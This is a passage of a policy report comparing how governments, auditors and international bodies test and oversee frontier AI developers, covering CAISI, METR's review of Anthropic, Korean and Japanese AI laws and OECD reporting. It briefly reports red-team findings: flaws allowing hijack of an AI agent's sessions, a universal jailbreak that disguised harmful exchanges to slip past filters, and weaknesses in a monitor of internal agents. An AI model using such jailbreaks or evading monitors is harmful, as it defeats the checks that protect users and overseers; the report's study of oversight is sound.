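Government testing is arguably the strongest voluntary scheme, judged by what companies hand over. Signatories to the White House accord gave the government nothing, and companies following the EU code mainly produce documents. CAISI and the British institute get access to the model itself, sometimes without its safeguards, and can check a developer's conclusions with their own experiments.

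Government testing has also led to fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining these flaws with another known type of attack, the testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the system but found the flaws in the version OpenAI had already released, so the case supports continued testing after release more than testing before it.

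OpenAI also said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering changes. Anthropic said the same month that British and American testers had found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges to get them past the company's filters, and that it had restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one gap. These examples come from the companies, which have little reason to publicise advice they ignored. Still, they show that government testers found problems that well-funded developers had missed.

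Only four of the eleven frontier developers have announced agreements with CAISI, including the three American companies with the strongest models. An agreement also doesn't guarantee access to every model before release. *Time* reported in August 2025 that Google DeepMind had given the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's public release that March. Because these schemes are voluntary, a company can skip a test when a competitor is about to launch.

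Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how testers got around a safeguard could help an attacker, and companies would share less if officials published their trade secrets. But neither is a reason for the government to hide the procedure, the list of participants or a general summary of the results. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the public shouldn't have to accept claims about AI out of trust in institutions when verifiable evidence is possible.

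CAISSI used to publish more. In June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting the centre, and Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the administration about reports that officials had told it to stop publishing its findings. He supported the NSA's role but asked that CAISSI keep publishing where possible, partly because its research on DeepSeek's security weaknesses had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. CAISSI continued to publish some findings after the *Journal*'s report, since its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week later. By August, members of Congress were asking why its reports had stopped.

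The centre's independence is now in doubt as well. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

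Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money, which it badly needs. The centre has lacked stable leadership. One director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in.

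Moving the testing staff from the Commerce Department to the White House may make their results more likely to change a model's launch. But when the results are secret, outsiders can't tell whether an official has softened them, and a developer can't easily show that the government treated it worse than a competitor. Publishing results regularly would reduce both problems, even if the staff moved.

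Britain's institute is a better example of voluntary testing that informs the public, but it depends on companies based in another country. The June directive barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, a ban that on its face would have covered British government testers. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework also prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose pre-release access to the most capable models, even when the companies are willing to provide it.

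## Audits and certification by private bodies

The six companies behind the September accord have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor. "Audit" can mean at least three kinds of work, and a company could pass any one of them and fail the others. A certification firm can check that a company has procedures for managing AI, an outside laboratory can test a model, and a reviewer can examine whether a developer kept to its own safety framework.

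| Type of review | What the reviewer sees | Who pays | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, records and staff | The company | A certificate stating its scope |
| Outside evaluation of a model | The model, usually through an API | The developer, or donors if the evaluator is a charity | Often a summary in the developer's model report, sometimes the evaluator's own report |
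| Review against the developer's own framework | Internal reports, test data and staff | The developer, or donors in METR's case | Whatever the agreement with the developer allows |

### Certificates for management systems

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, assigned roles and routine checks an organisation uses to control its AI work. A private certification firm reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow what the documents say. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The detailed audit report usually stays private.

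At least two of the eleven frontier developers hold a certificate. Anthropic announced one in January 2025, and Google has one for its cloud services. Microsoft and Amazon also have certificates for products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Amazon Bedrock. There is no official count of certified frontier developers, because ISO writes standards and leaves certification to other bodies.

The standard is open to any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI, so an insurer with a claims assistant can earn the same certificate as Anthropic. It sets no limits on dangerous capabilities. If a developer's policy requires two managers to approve the biological risk tests before each release, the auditor can check a few releases for both approvals, but doesn't repeat the tests or judge whether the pass mark was too lenient. A certificate therefore gives business customers some assurance that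 a company is organised, but hardly any evidence about whether its latest model could help someone make a pathogen.

### Outside tests of models

Private evaluators test models much as the government institutes do, and they also depend on the developer for access. In August 2025, for example, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato later said that it had left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on that, but they know what kind of material is missing.

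The EU code gives outside evaluators a firmer role than any American law now in force. An appendix to its safety chapter requires signatories to have independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A company that found nobody qualified must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. That exception could become a loophole, since few organisations can test for these risks and the company judges who is qualified.

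### The audit clause that California dropped

California came close to requiring the third type of review. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) amended SB 53 to require large developers to get a yearly third-party audit of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. It was removed by September, and the committee listed the removal first among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

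Two other provisions were lost with less notice, but may matter as much. The July text would have required developers to publish how long outside evaluators had access to a model before release, whether the evaluators were independent, and what limits the developer placed on their work or on what they could disclose. The final law requires only a summary of how far third parties were involved. The July text also barred developers from using contracts to stop risk assessors from taking information to the attorney general. Legislators later removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

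Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. The requirement takes effect in January 2028, two years earlier than California's would have. Until then, any audit of an American frontier developer's framework will be voluntary.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

The most detailed example of such a voluntary review is METR's work on Anthropic in 2026. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

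The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal, even within one year.

| METR's work | What METR saw | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Internal models with their reasoning, and non-public evidence | Which non-public evidence METR could disclose |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Whether METR could publish, and every part of the text |
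| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redaction of any non-public information |

The pilot led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which was based on evidence from all four companies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic didn't use its veto or redact anything in the October review. They had taken on the work before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators in mid-October.

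In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team the "employee-like access" that Dario Amodei had promised in September. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and desks.

METR's main assessment covered 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. They neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

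Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

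METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A 12-fold personal speed-up is compatible with a 2-fold company-wide speed-up, because an engineer can set up ten experiments in a day and still wait weeks for a training run.

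The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable.

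### Anthropic's August risk report

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

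METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Given the uncertainty, 1.97 is not meaningfully different from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close to two the company thought it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than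 on what it had observed from current models. The review may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees willing to talk. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the researchers published an open letter denying that they had mishandled anything, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

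Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident involving its agents. He said talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

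OpenAI said an investigation found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

The two accounts conflict on motive, but less on the facts than it first appears. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator could pass on something outside the agreed limits, and a company could use a minor breach as a pretext. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information was involved, so outsiders have no good way to tell which explanation is right.

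The effect on audits is the same whoever is right. The three researchers feared that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Employees who can't tell which conversations with METR could get them fired have a reason to say as little as possible. California's whistleblower protection does little to help, because it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator.

### When an audit counts as a check

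Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't remove its supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

METR is only partly independent of the companies it reviews. It is funded by donations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it uses free access and computing from those companies. It has disclosed that some staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member was offered a job at the company and declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable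 ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges is right about authority but too dismissive of the work. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a question the company cared about, weeks before its share offering, and told readers how much was missing. A captured reviewer would probably have done neither. But both actions depended on METR's character and Anthropic's consent. METR noted that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies, and a less scrupulous auditor would feel the same pressure but not disclose it.

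An auditor's access has to include the right to choose what to examine. A company that can decline requests or drop a line of inquiry can steer the audit without editing the report. If the company keeps that power, the auditor should at least be free to publish a list of what it asked for and didn't get.

Deciding what to publish is harder, because the reasons for redaction aren't only commercial. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anyone worried about the pace of AI has some reason to accept that argument. Cotra (2026) makes the opposing case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own view, partly because that is how anyone can tell a good evaluator from a friendly one.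 Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation at OpenAI, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

A regulator could resolve much of this conflict by reading the full version in confidence, as the EU's AI Office already does with unredacted model reports from signatories. This would also give the evidence to someone who can order a company to fix problems, which METR can't do. When METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified the repairs, Bot Mutiny reported.

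Even a well-protected auditor needs something specific to check. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should focus on producing evidence for now. The Illinois auditors will face the same problem in 2028. They could have tested the numerical limit on dishonesty that xAI dropped from its framework, but the general statement that replaced it gives them very little to measure.

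## Lighter rules in South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, India and Singapore

None of the eleven frontier developers has its headquarters in South Korea, Japan, Britain, India or Singapore. Governments there want information from foreign companies that they can't easily inspect, and they have mostly asked for it with little threat of penalties. South Korea has a law with small fines that it hasn't begun to collect, and Japan's law has no fines. In 2024 Britain promised a law on frontier models, but it hasn't passed one. India and Singapore rely mainly on guidance.

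### South Korea's missing representatives

South Korea's AI Basic Act puts its main safety duties on developers of models above a compute threshold. They must identify, assess and reduce a model's risks throughout its life, run a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that officials acknowledged no model in the world yet met the threshold. Developers have released larger models since, so that may have changed.

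The rule on domestic representatives already applies. According to the lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, an AI company with no address or office in South Korea must name a representative there if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total sales of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year
- sales of at least 10 billion won from AI services
- an average of at least 1 million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year
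- an earlier fine for defying an order under the act

The representative must have an address in the country and speak Korean well enough to deal with officials and users. The representative submits the results on frontier models and helps with the safety measures for "high-impact" systems, a category for sensitive uses such as medicine and hiring. The representative can also ask the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact. If the representative breaks the law in this work, the company is liable.

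Naming a representative and reporting it to the ministry are among the easiest duties to meet in any AI law. Six and a half months after the act took effect, only Anthropic had done both, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). Google had applied and was correcting its paperwork, and OpenAI had not finished.

A ministry official told ZDNet Korea that the duty depends on who runs the service, so a company with a local subsidiary may still need a representative if it runs the service from headquarters abroad.

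People in the industry gave ZDNet Korea two explanations for the delay. The big developers had been talking to the ministry since before the act took effect, so the formal step didn't seem urgent. Some may also have been waiting for a bill, introduced in May, that would make foreign companies choose their Korean subsidiary first. The ministry planned to meet the companies by the end of the year and press them to register.

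The fine gives them little reason to hurry. It is a flat 20 million won, roughly $14,000, however often a company breaks the rule. For a company that just meets the sales condition:

fine / yearly sales = 20 million / 1 trillion = 0.002%

California's maximum penalty, for a company at that state's revenue threshold, would be a hundred times as large a share of revenue as the Korean fine. The ministry isn't collecting the Korean fine during the grace period, which lasts until at least 22 January 2027.

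If a developer fails to submit its safety results, the ministry must first order it to comply, and can fine it up to 30 million won only if it defies the order.

The same companies have complied better with an older Korean rule. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all named representatives under the country's privacy law, although the regulator advised them to replace their law firms or other outside representatives with their own subsidiaries. The regulator had fined Google and Meta a combined 100 billion won in 2022, so the companies knew it was prepared to punish them.

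South Korea's competition regulator has told large foreign platforms, including Google and OpenAI, to name representatives for consumer disputes by 21 January 2027 or risk an immediate investigation (Lee, 2026, *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*). If OpenAI meets that deadline but still hasn't registered under the AI act, the threat of an investigation will be the most likely reason for the difference.

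Korean companies were not much better prepared. In December 2025, a month before the act took effect, 98% of the AI start-ups surveyed by Startup Alliance weren't ready to comply.

### Japan's duty to cooperate

The two provisions of Japan's AI Promotion Act that matter most to companies carry no penalties. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, describes both. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with national and local government policies. Article 16 requires the government to gather information on AI, analyse cases in which its misuse has violated people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice or "other necessary measures".

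Japan's Cabinet Office used Article 16 early, choosing sexual deepfakes and AI in hiring for its first two studies and publishing the findings. The office found that apps had made sexual deepfakes easy to produce and that a non-profit was recording more victims. AI tools for job interviews, pay reviews and staffing were on sale, but only some companies used them. In both cases, officials planned to keep watching and to consider countermeasures. The studies gave the government a better picture of the market but did not require any developer to change a model.

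A harder test came in January 2026, when X users were making sexual images of real people with xAI's Grok. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X for immediate improvements. X had not responded by 16 January, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). The minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said the government would consider every option, including legal measures. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that the government might issue guidance under the AI law, which X could also lawfully have ignored.

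Japan also has voluntary intellectual property guidelines that urge AI companies to disclose how they collect training data (Japan Today, *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*). When the government adopted them, the Japanese public was sceptical because they aren't binding, according to *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (V, 2026).

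By autumn the government had lost confidence in voluntary cooperation. In October, a working group began to review the law. One member said collecting information voluntarily worked in some places and not in others. Another pointed out that Article 16 is written for cases where someone's rights have already been violated, so officials may not be able to demand a report when harm is only likely. The group wrote in its outline of 18 November that unnamed companies had refused to cooperate with Article 16 investigations, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026).

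The outline would place legal duties on providers of highly capable AI that could cause serious harm through cyberattacks, terrorism with biological, nuclear or similar weapons, or unexpected behaviour. Providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm, and the government could demand information and issue orders. The duties would also cover foreign services once enough people in Japan used them. An insurer that only builds a claims assistant on a covered model would probably not have the same duties as the model's provider.

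Penalties would apply only to companies that ignored a demand for information or an official instruction, so a developer would not be penalised for poor safeguards alone. This makes sense as a response to Article 16 because the government's main problem has been companies that don't answer.

On 27 November, a government panel outlined a draft bill along these lines, which the government wants to submit to parliament (*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026)). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum penalties at 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies that defy orders and a year in prison for individuals. These figures could change before the bill becomes law.

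### Britain's promised bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government said it would seek to legislate for companies developing the most powerful AI models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the government's testing institute more independence. Ministers then postponed it. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that they were reluctant to diverge from the Trump administration. In early December 2026 Britain still had no such law.

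The United Kingdom relies on existing regulators, which each apply five general principles to AI in their own field. The Information Commissioner deals with personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority with banks and Ofcom with online platforms. This works fairly well for a lender's credit model or a hospital's diagnostic tool. But no regulator has the job of checking whether a developer's new model could help someone make a weapon. The AI Security Institute can test for that, but only if the developer agrees.

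Ofcom's response to Grok shows that an existing law, the Online Safety Act, can apply to AI. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave the company four days to explain how it was protecting users, and opened a formal investigation the following week, according to National Technology News' *Japan ‘launches government probe’ into Grok*. Under the Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. That percentage is more than three times the EU's maximum percentage for a general-purpose model.

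However, the act covers platforms where users share content and was not written for chatbots. Ofcom said in February that it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, even though the same model was producing them. The government announced that month that it would close this gap.

### Guidance in India and Singapore

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They set out seven principles and conclude that existing laws can deal with most of AI's risks for now. The guidelines encourage companies to publish transparency reports, give users a way to complain and make voluntary commitments. Companies don't sign the guidelines or report under them, so participation can't be counted.

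India has achieved more with its older internet law, under which a platform can lose its legal protection for what users post. During the Grok affair, the ministry demanded that X remove unlawful content and punish the users responsible, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Indian officials told reporters that X then blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. In February 2026 the government used the same law to require labels on AI-generated content and much faster removal of illegal material.

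Singapore's government published a guidance framework for generative AI in 2024 and another for AI agents in January 2026. It also offers free, optional software for testing AI systems: AI Verify, which it launched in 2022 for older kinds of model, and Project Moonshot, for language models.

Some of Singapore's participation figures don't show how many companies have used AI Verify, its AI testing software. At the launch, the government named ten organisations that had "tested and/or provided feedback", including Google, Meta, Microsoft and the bank DBS. A company could be listed for commenting on the software without running it. More than 200 organisations have since joined the AI Verify Foundation, but joining doesn't mean they have tested anything. Since the software is open source, a company can also use it without telling anyone.

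Two exercises provide firmer evidence. In a 2025 pilot, 17 organisations, including Changi General Hospital and Standard Chartered, let 16 specialist firms test AI applications they were using or developing. In late 2024, participants from nine Asian countries tried to draw culturally biased answers from four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama.

Outsiders ran tests in both exercises, and the second included models from two frontier developers. But neither tested for severe risks such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and a bad result couldn't delay a release.

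### The five compared

| Country | Who takes part | What they hand over | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In August 2026, only Anthropic had registered a representative | Contact details; safety results for any model above the threshold | Ministry of Science and ICT | Small fines, on hold until at least January 2027 |
| Japan | Companies that choose to answer; some have refused | Answers to official enquiries | Cabinet Office | Guidance or advice; the government plans penalties |
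| United Kingdom | Developers that agree to testing; online platforms must comply with Ofcom | Access to models; evidence of user protection | AI Security Institute; Ofcom | Nothing for refusing a test; large fines under the Online Safety Act |
| India | No sign-up to the guidelines | Nothing under the guidelines | Nobody for the guidelines; the IT ministry for online content | Nothing under the guidelines; platforms can lose legal protection |
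| Singapore | Volunteers, including 17 organisations in the 2025 pilot | Access to an application or model | Private testers, or the company itself | Nothing |

Britain gets the most valuable access from frontier developers, because its institute can test models before they are released. Singapore has the best evidence of tests on products that organisations already use.

### Do light rules attract cooperation?

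The case for light rules is that companies share more with officials who aren't preparing to punish them, and invest where regulation is mild. British testing supports the first claim, since OpenAI and Anthropic have given the institute access that no British law could demand. But the institute also offers developers expert help that few other governments can match, and Japan's experience suggests that light rules without that expertise get less cooperation.

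The evidence on investment is weaker. Anthropic opened a Seoul office in June 2026, after the AI Basic Act took effect (Nam, 2026, *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem*). *South Korea Passes World’s First AI Laws* (Bordoloi, 2026) raises the worry that the act could stifle AI development. The new office counts against that worry, but it doesn't show that the act's light penalties attracted the company. Anthropic also has offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich, where it faces much larger fines. Developers probably choose these cities mainly for their customers and engineers.

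Critics reply that foreign developers can ignore rules that carry no penalties, and X's silence in January is their best example. xAI did change Grok, announcing on 14 January that it had stopped users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Japan's request became public two days later, after Ofcom had opened its investigation, Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok, and India had made its demand. Japan may have added some pressure in private, but the other countries' actions gave xAI stronger reasons to act.

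DeepSeek is a clearer case. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator got the company to suspend new downloads of its app after finding problems with how it handled users' data. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, let users keep their prompts out of training, and returned to Korean app stores about ten weeks later, in late April. Losing new customers in a large market led the company to make changes that guidance might never have achieved.

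Of these five countries' AI-specific rules, South Korea's rule on representatives most plausibly changed a frontier developer's behavior, because Anthropic registered before the ministry could fine it. The change was small, and Anthropic is an unusually willing participant. At the Japanese working group's hearing in November, it said that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also asked for one evaluation and one report to count in several countries.

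Google was more cautious at the same hearing. It warned against rigid rules and opposed any requirements that developers must meet before offering a model, but said safety standards should apply to every company, whatever its size or home country.

The two American companies differed on how strict the rules should be. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, was more concerned about who would obey them, arguing that if Japan couldn't enforce its rules abroad, the burden would fall on domestic companies. The planned penalties would make the rules easier to enforce against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have offices and large customers in Japan. They would have less effect on a foreign developer that has no business there but whose open model anyone in Japan can download.

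## International reporting, declarations and treaties

Anthropic told the Japanese working group that it wanted one report to count in several countries. The closest thing to this is the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for the G7. A company fills it in once, and anyone can read the answers. But no government has to accept those answers as fulfilling a legal duty, and the OECD warns participants that a report doesn't amount to compliance with any other framework.

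### What a company reports

The G7 governments started the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and agreed later that year on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as assessing risks before release and protecting models from theft. A questionnaire on the code groups these actions under seven themes: risk assessment, security, transparency, internal governance, marking AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

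The first version of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework had 39 questions, mostly open-ended. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that the first 24 reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused on a single model. A company choosing an AI supplier might therefore find a general testing policy in one report and tests of a particular model in another, with no good way to compare them.

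Many questions covered whether an organisation did something, but not how. Companies described attacking their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most also did not distinguish current practices from planned ones. Some of the largest developers mainly linked to documents they had published elsewhere, so these reports probably add little for readers who know their safety frameworks and system cards.

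According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it answered every question and that its links work. The organisation itself attests that its information is accurate, and nobody verifies this. The OECD can remove an organisation from its online list of participants for giving false information or for acting against its own report, but a journalist or former employee would probably have to expose the problem first.

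Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, was simplified at participants' request. They wanted drop-down menus and clearer guidance, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*.

Smaller firms had struggled most, since they had fewer staff to write a report and often couldn't see how their suppliers had trained the underlying models. The new version combines tick boxes with short descriptions, has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI, and covers agents. Tick boxes let readers count how many organisations report a practice. Ticking a box also takes less effort than writing an explanation, so the counts could rise even if companies don't change what they do.

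### Who has reported, and who came back

The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a draft between July and September 2024. The first public round had produced 19 reports by April 2025 and 25 by the end of that year. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* records that another 31 organisations reported between June and September 2026. Four more had reported by 19 November, making 35 for the year.

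The number of frontier developers filing reports did not grow between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic reported again in 2026, and Google apparently did too. Meta and xAI have never filed a report. Other filers include Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which has filed two reports.

The five Chinese frontier developers are also missing, but they are probably ineligible. An organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China meets none of these conditions. Three of the six eligible frontier developers take part.

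In May the OECD (2026) named Mistral, the sixth, among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report under the new version. By 19 November about 20 of them had reported, but Mistral had not. The OECD will include Mistral in its next full analysis if it submits a report by 15 January 2027.

Organisations are supposed to report every year. Of the 25 that reported in 2025, 16 (64%) had filed again by 19 November 2026. The nine that hadn't include Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21. Amazon had pledged in May to report again, but its only report dates from 31 October 2025, so it has missed the twelve-month limit. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had submitted a report.

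### What the OECD found in the reports

The OECD's first analysis found that large companies tended to look at broad risks such as large-scale misuse, while small ones concentrated on problems in their own sector. Many organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only a few big technology companies had adopted technical marks for AI-generated content. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) noted that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

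The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* covers the 2026 reports of 31 organisations, 26 of which build or use AI agents. Of those 26, 20 report specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. Assessing the whole system matters because the same model can be fairly harmless in a claims assistant that only reads documents and much riskier in one that can also send payments. The counts reflect only what the organisations reported, so the other 18 may also do such assessments, and the eight may not do them well.

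### Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

None of the governments' declarations at the four summits is legally binding.

| Summit | Who signed | Who stayed out | What the signatories agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No prominent refusal | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; governments will cooperate on understanding the risks |
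| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China | To work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies | United States and United Kingdom | Principles for inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and international bodies | None of the large AI powers | Voluntary cooperation under seven headings |

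The Bletchley Declaration is notable mainly because both the United States and China signed it. It said that developers of frontier models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, but it did not set any tests. The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

In Seoul, ministers agreed to develop proposals for common risk thresholds before the Paris summit. China took part in the meeting but didn't sign the statement. The Paris text contained no common thresholds, so the governments' statement in Seoul had less effect than the pledge companies made there to publish safety frameworks.

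The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. Vice President JD Vance, speaking for the United States at the summit, warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry.

Both signed in New Delhi a year later, along with China and Russia, according to ThePrint (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), published a few days later, lists 89 countries and the EU. Some governments probably joined after the summit closed.

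The New Delhi Declaration was easy to sign because it contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. Its seven headings include wider access to AI, economic growth and skills. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the summit as a decisive shift in focus from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits.

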